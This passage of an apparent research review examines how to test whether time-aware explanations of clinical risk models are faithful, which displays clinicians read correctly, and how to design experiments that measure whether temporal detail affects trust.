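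Researchers can also test a model on invented patients who get worse. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, took data from real intensive care patients with healthy readings and made one or three vital signs worsen over 48 hours. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 resulting cases should count as high risk. Three models flagged 44% on average, and one model flagged none of the cases with three worsening signs. Twelve cases are very few, and Pias and colleagues acknowledge that their invented patients differ from the training data. Still, a display for such a model could show a steep decline in blood pressure next to a risk estimate that had barely changed.

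### Removing the highest-ranked readings

The next check is to remove the readings that the explanation ranks highest. If the explanation is faithful, this should change the prediction more than removing random readings. With a baseline of zero, A's top entry is today's breathlessness, and setting it to zero cuts the risk from 55% to 1.5%. Setting temperature to its baseline cuts the risk only to 45%. Researchers call the effect of removing the top readings comprehensiveness. A related measure, sufficiency, is how much the prediction changes when only the top readings remain.

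The test can fail when some readings raise the prediction and others lower it. Removing B's breathlessness score for today lowers the log-odds by 4.4, but also removing the score from three days ago brings the total drop to only 2.0, because the two effects partly cancel. Jang and colleagues showed this effect on MIMIC-III by masking the top tenth of readings according to integrated gradients. When they ranked readings by the size of their attributions, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same, compared with only 85.5% when they ranked by signed value, which tends to select readings that move the prediction in the same direction. Removing readings one at a time and adding up the changes avoids the cancellation, and by that measure the ranking by size did better.

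The result also depends on what replaces a removed reading. A zero may be unrealistic. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, mainly used the patient's nearest other reading of the same measurement, which keeps the record realistic. But if the measurement changes slowly, the replacement is almost the same as the original, and the prediction will hardly change even if the model relies on that reading.

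*TimeSliver* (2026) instead retrains the model on only the top-ranked time points. This avoids testing the model on inputs unlike its training data, but it produces a different model. The new model's accuracy shows whether those time points contain useful information, not whether the original model used them.

Average scores can also hide problems. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) examines why removal scores can differ between classes, using artificial time series in which the researchers knew which points were important. For a medical model, it makes sense to report scores for high-risk and low-risk patients separately.

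### Which methods pass the removal test

The reproducibility study *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attribution methods on data from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Fan and colleagues trained three neural networks to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, which gave nine combinations of model and task. Two of the networks use attention, a component that weights some parts of the record more heavily than others. For each method, they combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one score and compared it with the score for random importance values.

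| Method | How it works | Beat random values |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | Attention weights combined with gradients | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope between baseline and actual values | 9 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | Shapley values estimated from samples | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | Gradients corrected for side effects of attention | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | Differences from the baseline, traced through the network | 6 of 9 |
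| LIME | A simple model fitted around one prediction | 6 of 9 |

The Chefer method works only on models that use attention, so it was tested in only six combinations. It beat integrated gradients in four of them and ran about 15 times faster. Raw attention weights, by contrast, scored below integrated gradients on three of the four models where Yeo and colleagues tested both.

Fan and colleagues call KernelSHAP and LIME computationally infeasible because explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality dataset would take an estimated 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. That is an obstacle to auditing all of a hospital's patients, but KernelSHAP would take under eight seconds per case, which a nurse who wanted a single explanation could probably tolerate. Faithfulness is the better reason to avoid both methods, since integrated gradients were more faithful than KernelSHAP in seven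 of the nine combinations and more faithful than LIME in all nine.

Comparing a time-aware explanation's top-ranked readings with random readings is too easy a test, because a method could pass by picking the right blood test at the wrong hour. A stricter test would compare the top-ranked readings with other readings of the same feature, so that only the timing differed.

### Changing the baseline or the method

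A developer can also recompute the explanation with another baseline or method. If the same readings still rank highest, the result at least doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, DeepLIFT and a related method, GradientSHAP, agreed strongly on which recording channels mattered overall. But both methods rely on gradients and a baseline, so they could share errors, and agreement about channels is weak evidence about timing.

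Disagreement between explanations is also hard to interpret. An entry's sign can change with the baseline even when both versions are correct, as with A's reading from three days ago. The developer then has to decide which comparison the user needs and state it on the display. If two methods use the same baseline and still disagree, at least one may be unfaithful, and a removal test can help show which.

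### Explanations that change every five minutes

These problems get worse when a model keeps updating its prediction. Yadav and Subbian applied 14 methods to a model that estimates, every five minutes, whether an intensive care patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. They examined two patients, each with seven days of data on 231 features.

One difficulty was choosing which prediction to explain. Most of the methods give a separate map of attributions for every prediction, and maps from five minutes apart differed markedly even in two patients who were already in circulatory failure. It is also unclear how to combine the maps, because averaging them all could give a different account of the days before the failure than using a rolling window.

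Another problem was that some methods designed for time series gave attributions that jumped abruptly, although the patients' readings changed gradually. Yadav and Subbian preferred DynaMask and ExtremalMask, two methods that mask parts of the record to learn which ones matter. These methods gave smoother attributions and highlighted readings shortly before the failure.

Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye and calculated no faithfulness scores. DynaMask explicitly favours smooth results, so its maps can be smooth without being accurate. In Yeo and colleagues' removal tests, it scored below integrated gradients on all five models. The nearly empty maps that Yadav and Subbian criticised could be right if the model relies almost entirely on the current readings. Holding the earlier readings constant would have shown whether it does.

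### Why clinicians' ratings can't replace these tests

Yeo and colleagues tested how faithful their explanations were to the model and what clinicians thought of them. Their method, the temporal island sparse autoencoder (TI-SAE), learns to rebuild a trained prediction model's internal representation of a patient from a dictionary of 1,280 recurring patterns. Each pattern links a few measurements to one or more time windows. A language model names the patterns, for example "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output). Another component picks the patterns that drive a particular prediction.

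For each of 50 intensive care episodes, a language model wrote one explanation from TI-SAE's top patterns and another from the readings that integrated gradients ranked highest. Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared the two. The table shows the majority votes and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

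| Question | Preferred TI-SAE | Preferred integrated gradients | Tie | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do? | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Which is more faithful to its source analysis? | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

The specialists clearly preferred TI-SAE for its clinical concepts, but on faithfulness they had no preference as a group and agreed no better than chance. They disagreed partly because some were readier than others to call a tie, with one specialist doing so for 45 of the 50 pairs and another for none.

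Even perfect agreement would not have shown that either explanation described the prediction model, because the specialists judged whether each text matched the analysis behind it, and that analysis could have been wrong about the model. The language model also received the patient's full table of readings, and Yeo and colleagues warn that it can write a fluent explanation from any source.

The two methods did differ on the removal test. TI-SAE scored higher than integrated gradients on four of the five models but lower on the fifth (0.016 against 0.067). Its lead on the other four is somewhat inflated, because it is trained to choose patterns that preserve the prediction, which is close to what the test measures. And when Yeo and colleagues took the time windows out of TI-SAE, its score on one task fell only from 0.149 to 0.145. The test therefore provides little evidence for the part of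 the explanation that describes when something mattered.

One explanation method can also seem more clinically plausible than another while being less faithful to the model. On the model where TI-SAE did badly, a method called WinIT was the best at highlighting readings that a standard severity score counts as abnormal. Yet removing its top-ranked readings changed the prediction less than half as much as removing those chosen by integrated gradients. A clinician who judged the explanations only by whether they made medical sense could easily have picked the less faithful one.

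## Choosing a display that users want and can read

An accurate explanation can still mislead people if they misread the display. For example, a nurse could take the −2.4 as good news about patient B. Developers need to know both which displays clinicians want and which they read correctly, because the most popular display isn't always the one they read best.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians often say they think in trends. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024), Blythe, Naicker and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals, where a warning score uses vital signs from a single moment. One doctor called the trend "the biggest thing", because a fast heart rate may be normal for one patient and new for another. Another complained about night-time calls for patients whose blood pressure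 was always low and had only dropped from 95 to 89, below the alert threshold of 90. The doctors wanted a single screen showing the patient's medications, trends in vital signs, and the size and direction of each input's effect on the prediction.

Intensive care staff in Bristol gave similar answers in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024). One of the seven doctors and nurses said "it's all about the trend". Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) mostly liked a bar chart of Shapley values, but some wanted it to include normal ranges and a more dynamic view of measurements over time.

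Most of these requests are for the patient's readings, so they are weak evidence that clinicians want attributions spread over time. They also provide little evidence about trust. Blythe and colleagues compared their interviews with an earlier study that focused on clinicians' trust in models, and noted that their own participants did not share that concern.

### Five ways to show a change

The table shows how five displays could present breathlessness for patients A and B. The numbers are log-odds from the invented model with a baseline of zero. In the heatmap, red marks readings that raised the estimate and blue marks readings that lowered it.

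| Display | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Trend words | Breathlessness (risen in three days) | Breathlessness (unchanged in three days) |
| Line chart with marked points | A line from 1 up to 4, with both readings marked | A line that starts and ends at 4, with both readings marked |
| Force plot or bar chart by day | Today +4.4, three days ago −0.6 | Today +4.4, three days ago −2.4 |
| Heatmap of readings and attributions | A 1 on pale blue, then a 4 on dark red | A 4 on mid-blue, then a 4 on dark red |
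| Written account | "Breathlessness rose from 1 to 4 in three days, which raised the estimated risk." | "Breathlessness is high, which raised the estimated risk, but it has not changed in three days." |

Trend words take up the least space and add the least to a static list. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) give an early example in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*. They showed 21 nurses and doctors at a children's hospital five prototype displays for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Some of the model's features already described changes. For example, "Cr change from min > 0.35" means that creatinine, a measure of kidney function, has risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest value. The participants asked for simpler wording, and the final display uses "Cr has increased since minimum value".

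That phrase doesn't show how large the rise was or when it happened. Participants also wanted to see the size of the increase, the current value and the minimum. The phrase can also mislead. If breathlessness rose from 1 to 6 and then fell to 4, it has increased since its minimum, although the patient is now getting better.

A line chart avoids this problem because it shows the whole course. Barda and colleagues' participants used line charts to look for measurement errors, judge trends and work out what was normal for a patient. They also asked for marks on the points that the model had used, which would make the chart a partial explanation. The marks can show how much each point mattered if their size varies, as in AICare, but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction. Line charts also take up a lot of room because each type of measurement usually needs its own chart.

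Force plots and bar charts show the size of each contribution well. A force plot lines up the contributions end to end, so the reader can follow them from the baseline to the final estimate. For A, the log-odds start at −4, rise by 4.4 and 0.4, then fall by 0.6, ending at 0.2. A bar chart by day makes it easier to compare days. But neither shows the readings unless the developer adds them, so a reader has to infer from the bars that A got worse and B did not.

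A heatmap can show readings and attributions in the same grid, with the readings as numbers and the attributions as colours. It makes patterns across many measurements easy to spot, but people judge shades less precisely than lengths. The colours can also conflict with how clinicians are used to reading them, since the blue behind B's earlier 4 looks reassuring. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of health professionals' views, quotes a clinician who was confused by a simpler display in which the red items weren't at the top of the list.

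With a written account of the change, the reader doesn't have to work it out from separate cells. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of explanations for a model that reads clinical text, experts gave the highest interpretability ratings to symptom charts combined with short summaries. The symptom charts also did better than the older charts of individual words, so the text was not the only improvement. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) found that adding text to a chart of Shapley values helped laypeople most, while experts cared more about brevity.

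Sentences also make it easy to add claims that the attributions don't support. For example, "Breathlessness rose, so a flare-up is starting" adds a diagnosis to A's account in the table. A fixed template is safer than free text from a language model because the developer can check every sentence the template can produce.

These displays can be combined, as in Barda and colleagues' final design. A bar chart ranks groups of related features, and pointing at a group shows its individual features with trend words. A table gives the exact values, and selecting a feature opens its line chart with the relevant points marked. The researchers chose bars over a force plot because some participants found the force plot confusing. They left out the trend in the risk score, although several nurses had said that a recent rise could matter more than a risk that had been high for days. The paper doesn't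 test the final design on users.

### The most popular display was the hardest to read

In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026) surveyed 206 clinicians to compare three time-aware displays. Their model predicts whether an intensive care patient will need intubation (a breathing tube connected to a ventilator) within the next hour. It uses hourly values of ten measurements from the previous six hours. They built it with data on 4,608 patients from MIMIC-III, a third of whom needed intubation. Of the seven methods they tested, the best was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its AUROC was 0.94, slightly higher than those of the neural networks.

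Shapley values suggest that the model used the patients' history. The concentration of oxygen given to the patient in the current hour had the most influence overall, but earlier oxygen concentrations and breathing rates also ranked near the top.

Xian and colleagues showed individual patients' Shapley values as a force plot with time added, a bar chart of importance over time, and a heatmap that combined readings with attributions. They recruited clinicians through Prolific, an online panel of research participants, and kept 206 of 217 responses after quality checks. Clinicians answered seven multiple-choice comprehension questions and rated usefulness, ease of use and their intention to use the displays.

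| Display | Share who preferred it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | about 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

Clinicians also rated the heatmap easiest to use, although they gave three times as many wrong answers with it as with the force plot. They may not have noticed that they were misreading it. They had only a short time with each display, so they might have done better with practice.

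The gap in comprehension may be partly due to the questions. Average accuracy over the whole survey was 78%, well below 86%, the mean of the three displays' scores. The heatmap therefore probably had more of the seven questions than either of the other displays, and its questions may have been harder. A fairer test would ask the same questions about each display.

It is also unclear what the clinicians liked about the heatmap. It was the only display that showed readings and attributions together, while the other two left clinicians to combine the information themselves. Clinicians often ask for trends in readings, so many of the 55% may have voted for the heatmap because of the readings rather than the format. Adding the readings to the bar chart would have tested this.

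Xian and colleagues filled gaps in the data by carrying the last measurement forward or using the average for all patients. In any heatmap of these data, a row of identical numbers could therefore mean that a patient was stable or that nobody had taken a new measurement. A display should mark filled-in values so that clinicians can tell the difference.

The paper concludes that the format of an explanation significantly shapes clinicians' trust, but its survey measured comprehension, preference and willingness to use the display, not trust. All three displays included temporal detail, and no group saw a static explanation. The study can therefore help a developer choose among temporal displays, but it can't show that temporal detail raises trust.

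### How much detail fits into the work

Clinicians may prefer a shorter explanation without any history when they can choose one. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) presents a layered display for software that recommends ventilator settings. The main screen shows the recommendation, how certain it is, and a warning if any input looks unusual. A second screen gives more detailed explanations.

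Four doctors and four nurses at a German hospital met in separate groups to discuss mock-ups of the display. To show feature importance, they could choose a bar chart of the top seven features, a bar chart of all the features, or a heatmap of how importance had changed over past recommendations. Both groups chose the bar chart of the top seven. The doctors thought the heatmap could be useful for research but not for daily work, and the nurses thought it would not interest nursing staff.

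This result may not contradict the survey by Xian and colleagues, because the two heatmaps were quite different. Each column in Jung and colleagues' heatmap explained a separate recommendation, so it was a series of static explanations rather than one prediction divided over time. It also didn't show patient readings, and the main screen already showed trends in the important measurements. The study had only eight participants, so the result is at most a hint that clinicians have less use for a history of attributions when they can see the readings elsewhere.

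The nurses and doctors also disagreed about whether they needed the second screen. The nurses would have been happy with the main screen alone. They mostly found the feature importance chart easy to understand but tended to think it unsuitable for clinical work, while most of the doctors strongly agreed that it was suitable. If a developer shows an important change in a patient's condition only on the second screen, many nurses will probably miss it.

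Users often ask for a summary first, with details on demand. The review of health professionals' views found support for this design in four studies and warnings against complex or multi-page displays in five. Clark and colleagues' participants also wanted a very basic summary that they could click through for more.

Long histories make the problem worse. In *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data*, Hancox, Wong and colleagues (2026) built displays for a model that uses a patient's primary care record to estimate the risk of needing a hip replacement within five years. Each display is a network diagram in which stacks of medical codes represent visits, lines show the number of days between them, and colours show how much each visit or line influenced the prediction.

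Hancox and colleagues showed seven clinicians diagrams for five patients, made with four attribution methods. Six said the diagrams helped them understand the model at least slightly. Only two found the diagrams useful for clinical decisions, while three were neutral and two called them somewhat useless. Satisfaction fell as the patients' records got longer. The researchers concluded that the diagrams were too crowded for a general practitioner to use during an appointment, and recommended a summary of the most influential factors.

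The diagrams that clinicians found easiest to interpret may also have been the least faithful to the model. A method based on patterns inside the neural network got 15 of the 35 votes for easiest to interpret, more than any other. Hancox and colleagues also checked whether each method's importance values changed when they added random noise to the model's weights. In the versions illustrated in the paper, the values changed by an average of 0.03 for the most popular method and 4.40 for a method that scores the links between visits. An explanation that stays almost the same when the model changes this much probably reveals little about the model.

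### Choosing and testing a display

These studies suggest a procedure for choosing a display before any experiment on trust.

1. Check which changes over time affect the model's estimate, and present only those as reasons.
2. Write down the facts that users need to get from the display. For A, these might be that breathlessness rose from 1 to 4 in three days and that this rise increased the estimate.
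3. Draft two or three displays that contain the same facts. If one includes the patient's readings, the others should too.
4. Test them on real records, including long ones and ones with gaps, under the time pressure that users normally face.
5. Give every user the same comprehension questions for each display, with different patients and in varying order, and ask about preferences afterwards.
6. Set the minimum comprehension score in advance. Among the displays that reach it, choose the one that users prefer.

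The comprehension questions need to test whether users understand a number as well as whether they can find it. Jung and colleagues asked which feature had an importance of 80% and where to click to see more features. Both groups answered correctly, but questions like these would not show whether a nurse had misunderstood B's −2.4. The following questions for the invented patients cover more of the likely mistakes.

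| Question | Correct answer | Mistake it detects |
|---|---|---|
| How breathless was A three days ago? | 1 out of 10 | Not finding the reading |
| Has B's breathlessness improved in three days? | No | Taking a negative attribution as an improvement |
| If B had been less breathless three days ago, would today's estimate be higher or lower? | Higher | Assuming that every symptom raises the estimate |
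| Does the display show that A's fever will cause a flare-up? | No | Taking an attribution as a cause |
| For a model that uses only today's entries, did A's rise affect the estimate? | No | Answering from the diary instead of the explanation |

The last question needs a second display, made for a model that ignores the earlier days. This question is probably the most useful of the five, because users can answer most questions about A's rise correctly from the readings alone. To notice that the rise didn't affect this model's prediction, they have to read the explanation.

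Users should answer individually. Jung and colleagues recorded one answer per group, so a single well-informed member could have answered for everyone. Results for nurses and doctors should also be separate, since an average could hide the fact that a display works for only one profession.

A handful of users is enough to find common problems. If a quarter of all users would misread a display in a particular way, a test with eight people has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Measuring how many users understand a display takes more people. If 32 out of 40 answer a question correctly, the true rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%. Ratings vary even more from person to person. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), no pair of clinicians reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or actionable the explanations were.

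Asking users how they read a display isn't enough either. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked doctors' eye movements while they used AI advice with explanations, and found that the doctors' own accounts did not reliably reflect how they had interacted with it. In a small pilot, researchers can ask users to think aloud, or record which parts of the display users open and how long they take.

The minimum score should depend on how much harm a misreading could do. Xian and colleagues' heatmap would have met a minimum of 75% and been chosen because users preferred it, but a minimum of 90% would have ruled it out, and the force plot would have been chosen instead.

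## Designing a comparison in which only time differs

A test of whether temporal detail raises trust would be hard to interpret if it compared ratings from clinicians given a static list with ratings from clinicians given a time-aware display. Time-aware displays usually include the patient's past readings, and a nurse who sees A's rise in breathlessness might trust a high estimate more, whether or not the model used the rise.

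### Four displays of one prediction

A better experiment varies two things separately. Participants see either the past readings or only the latest ones, with attributions either summed over the days or split by day. The four resulting displays look like this for A's breathlessness with a baseline of zero.

| Display | Readings | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 4 today | +3.8 |
| List with history | 4 today, 1 three days ago | +3.8 |
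| Split list | 4 today | +4.4 for today, −0.6 for three days ago |
| Full display | 4 today, 1 three days ago | +4.4 for today, −0.6 for three days ago |

The plain list and the list with history give the same information about the model, so any difference in trust between them comes from seeing more patient data. Any difference between the list with history and the full display comes from learning when the readings mattered. The second comparison is more useful for a hospital, where clinicians can usually look up past readings anyway.

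Comparing the plain list with the split list tests the effect of the same timing information on people who can't see the history. If splitting the attributions raises trust only when the past readings are visible, the two factors interact. An interaction is plausible because an attribution of −0.6 for a day means little without that day's reading beside it.

Suppose average trust on a 7-point scale is 4.0 for both the plain list and the split list, and 4.4 for both the list with history and the full display. The obvious experiment compares only the plain list with the full display. Researchers would find a gain of 0.4 and attribute it to the time-aware explanation, although the whole gain came from the readings.

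The attributions in the split list can reveal the readings it is meant to hide. In the invented model, the entry for three days ago is always −0.6 times that day's reading, so a participant who noticed this could work out the missing 1. Lukassen and colleagues had a similar problem with written explanations that described the attributions. They never showed the text without the attributions, and tested its effect by adding it for judges who already had all the other information. By the same logic, the best comparison here is between the list with history and the full display, and researchers who can test only two displays should choose those. It is also the only comparison that works for a written account, because writing that breathlessness "rose from 1 to 4" reveals the 1.

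### Keeping everything else the same

All the displays need to show the same predictions from the same model for the same patients. The summed and split attributions should come from one method with one baseline, so that A's +4.4 and −0.6 add up to the +3.8 in the static list. That list should contain these sums, not just the attributions for the latest readings.

The model should also be a real one that has passed the checks for using the patient's history. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) left out 19 studies that only simulated an AI system, because real models and explanation methods have limits that a display has to account for.

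The format of an explanation can matter a great deal even when its content stays the same. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Some got no explanation, while others saw feature attributions as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a text. Among people with no experience of AI, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were about 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and about 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting had no clear effect. These estimates are rough (the 95% interval for the text runs from 2 to 22), but they are a good reason not to compare a static bar chart with a temporal heatmap. A fairer test would show both groups a bar chart and divide the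 bars by day for one group.

Small differences in how the software behaves can also interfere with the comparison. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics with and without explanations. Whenever the software gave an explanation, the rest of the screen blurred for a moment. The explanations didn't make people more satisfied, and the researchers suspect the interruption annoyed them.

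Past risk scores could also confound the comparison, because they can show how well the model has performed. Ooge and Verbert (2021), in *Trust in Prediction Models*, let four people with modelling experience explore forecasts of food prices, switching on one part of the chart at a time. Two of them trusted the model more after seeing how closely it fitted past prices. A medical chart could have the same effect if it showed the risk score climbing before an earlier flare-up, so past scores should appear in all the displays or in none.

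### A control for extra text

The full display also contains more material than the list with history, and extra material may persuade people regardless of its content. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) recounts the classic evidence, a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her copy five pages first. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed, and when she said she was in a rush, 94% did. But 93% also agreed when she gave only the obvious reason that she had to make copies.

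Researchers call such empty explanations placebic. Eiband and colleagues tested them in a mock-up of a nutrition app, with ten people in each group. One group got no explanations, one got real explanations, and one got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details because the algorithm required them. On a 5-point scale, the median answers to the trust questions were mostly 3 without explanations and 4 or higher with either kind. The app also recommended a salad for somebody who disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four people in each of the other groups. A difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time in groups of ten, so the result is only suggestive.

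Other studies have not found that empty explanations raise ratings. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested a website that recommended maths exercises to 37 teenagers. Telling them only that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation did not raise trust compared with telling them nothing. In the chess study, neither empty nor useful explanations made people more satisfied than no explanation.

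A more consistent finding is that satisfaction ratings don't distinguish empty explanations from useful ones. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) trained 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. An empty explanation might say that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. A useful one would say that people with long lifespans should claim later because their monthly payments will be larger. People given useful explanations were about as satisfied with the AI as those given empty ones, but on a later test without help, they were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for the other group.

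Extra text can also make some people agree less with an AI. Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, asked 225 people how far they agreed with an AI's labels for blurred photographs. The labels came with no explanation, a meaningful one, or an empty one along the lines of "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy." People who were uncomfortable with technology agreed most when there was no explanation.

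The evidence on length is mixed too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people judged whether a language model's answers were correct. Long explanations (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident in the answers than short ones (median 24 to 34 words), but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations slowed users down and made them less satisfied.

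Extra text could raise or lower trust, so researchers need to measure its effect. They can add a fifth display that shows the list with history and enough filler text to match the full display's length. The filler might read, "The system calculated this estimate automatically from the entries in the patient's diary." This is true but doesn't tell the reader which days mattered or how. If the full display raises trust more than this control does, the extra length can't explain the difference. If both raise trust equally, the timing information probably wasn't responsible. Charts are harder to match because readers will assume any extra bar means something. The simplest solution is to put the timing information in a short text beside the chart and the filler in the same place in the control.

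The control text should be uninformative but not wrong. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), poor explanations lowered people's agreement with a system even though its answers were just as accurate. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues likewise found in *My, my, how can I resist you?* that fewer people followed an AI when it came with plausible but made-up explanations. A wrong control text could therefore lower trust and make a time-aware explanation seem to raise it, even if that explanation had no effect.

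### Choosing the cases

The effect of temporal detail probably depends on how the patient's symptoms have changed, so the cases should include rising, stable and falling symptoms with the same readings today. A third invented patient, C, also has a breathlessness of 4 and a temperature of 38 °C today, but had a breathlessness of 7 three days ago. The model estimates C's risk at 3%, compared with 55% for A and 17% for B. In a plain list, a breathlessness of 4 would get +3.8 for A, +2.0 for B and +0.2 for C. A nurse who can't see the history might well think the model was erratic, and the past readings would explain the differences.

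Temporal detail is unlikely to help much in a study of only stable patients, while a study of only dramatic changes would exaggerate its everyday value. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each type of symptom course.

The cases also need to include wrong predictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. A study with only correct answers would have shown only the benefit. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) deliberately gave doctors some inaccurate advice.

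Researchers need a rule for when a risk estimate counts as wrong, because an estimate of 55% isn't right or wrong by itself. They could, for example, count an estimate as wrong if it is above the alert threshold and the patient stays well. Some of the errors should be ones a careful user could catch, like the mistyped 1 in A's diary, because no explanation can help anyone reject undetectable errors.

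Including more wrong predictions gives a better measure of over-reliance, but too many make the model unrealistically inaccurate. In the photograph study, 80% of the labels were correct, and in the dropout study the AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. A study of two displays could use 24 patients, eight for each course, with two wrong predictions in each group of eight. Each participant would see half of the patients with one display and half with the other.

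### Order, experience and reading time

In a within-subjects study, the order of the displays can affect the result. Someone who has already used the full display knows that the model takes past readings into account, and may remember this when using the list with history. That would make the difference between the displays look smaller. Half of the participants should therefore start with each display, and the researchers should check whether the result holds when they compare only the display each participant used first. They also need to swap the sets of patients between displays, so that each patient appears equally often with each one. Steyvers and colleagues did this with questions, showing each participant a question only once, in one style, while every question appeared in every style about equally often across participants.

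Even if researchers swap the order of the displays, participants who see both may guess the purpose of the study and give the ratings they think the researchers want. Others may see no reason to rate the same model differently because its display has changed. A between-subjects study, in which each participant sees only one display, avoids both problems but needs many more people.

Experienced and inexperienced users may respond differently, but to show this, researchers have to test the difference between the groups rather than test each group separately. Zhu and colleagues reported that their AICare interface reduced mental workload especially among junior clinicians. On a scale from 0 to 100, average workload fell from 51.5 to 45.7 for seven juniors and from 44.4 to 38.4 for nine seniors. Only the juniors' fall was statistically significant, but workload fell by about six points in both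 groups.

Experience with AI may matter as much as clinical experience. In the dropout study, when the AI was wrong and the participant's first choice was right, text explanations led 73% of people without AI experience to switch to the wrong answer, compared with 37% of those with it.

Participants may also barely read the explanations. In the same study, they spent less than five seconds looking at the AI's suggestion in 45% of cases. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. Those people weren't necessarily careless, because the instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. Those who decided within two seconds were also at least as accurate as those who took longer.

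A fairer check is to ask openly about the explanation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features the AI had highlighted before they could continue. This makes people read more carefully than they might on a busy ward, so the explanation could have less effect in practice. Researchers should also record reading time, but they shouldn't correct the results for it. People took four times as long with a text explanation as with none, and the extra thinking may be part of how an explanation persuades.

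### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure trust, according to Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, who reviewed 82 user studies of explained AI in healthcare. The common measures have different weaknesses.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scale | Ratings of several statements, combined into a score | The total can rise because of one component |
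| Single rating | The answer to one question about trust | People understand "trust" differently |
| Agreement | How often final decisions match the model's | It includes decisions people would have made anyway |
| Switching | How often people adopt the model's answer after first disagreeing | It misses changes that are too small to reverse a decision |
| Weight of advice | How far an estimate moves towards the model's | It is unstable when the two estimates start close together |

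Measuring trust with a scale instead of a single question can change a study's conclusion. In the maths study, real explanations significantly raised a combined score of trusting beliefs, intention to return and perceived transparency, but not the answer to a direct question about trust. The combined score may be more reliable because it uses more questions. However, people will rate a system as more transparent if it tells them more, so the score could rise even if they trust the system's recommendations no more than before.

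The parts of a scale are therefore worth examining as well as the total. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used the standard six-part Trust in Automation questionnaire. The total rose for rule-based, visual and language explanations, but five of the six parts rose for rules, three for visuals and only one for language. One of the parts that rose overall was propensity to trust, which is supposed to be a lasting trait. A short experiment is unlikely to have changed it, so some of the increase may reflect a generally more favourable mood.

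Long scales tire participants who have to answer them repeatedly. Ooge and Verbert wanted to collect ratings eight times, so they adapted four statements from an established 12-item scale. Two were favourable to the model and two unfavourable, which helps catch people who agree with everything. A shortened scale is a sensible compromise, but evidence that the full version works doesn't necessarily apply to it.

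Agreement is the simplest measure of behaviour. In *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (Rong, Castner and colleagues, 2022), five medical professionals agreed with 46.4% of a model's diagnoses from chest X-rays. They saw the model's answer before giving their own, so the figure doesn't show how much they relied on the model.

Asking participants for a decision both before and after they see the advice solves this problem. Switching is then the share of disagreements in which the participant adopts the model's answer, which was 43% in the dropout study. Cases where the model agrees with the first decision add almost no information, since participants in that study reversed such decisions less than 1% of the time. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed the advice only when it differed from the participant's first decision.

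Weight of advice uses estimates instead of yes-or-no decisions, so it can detect smaller changes:

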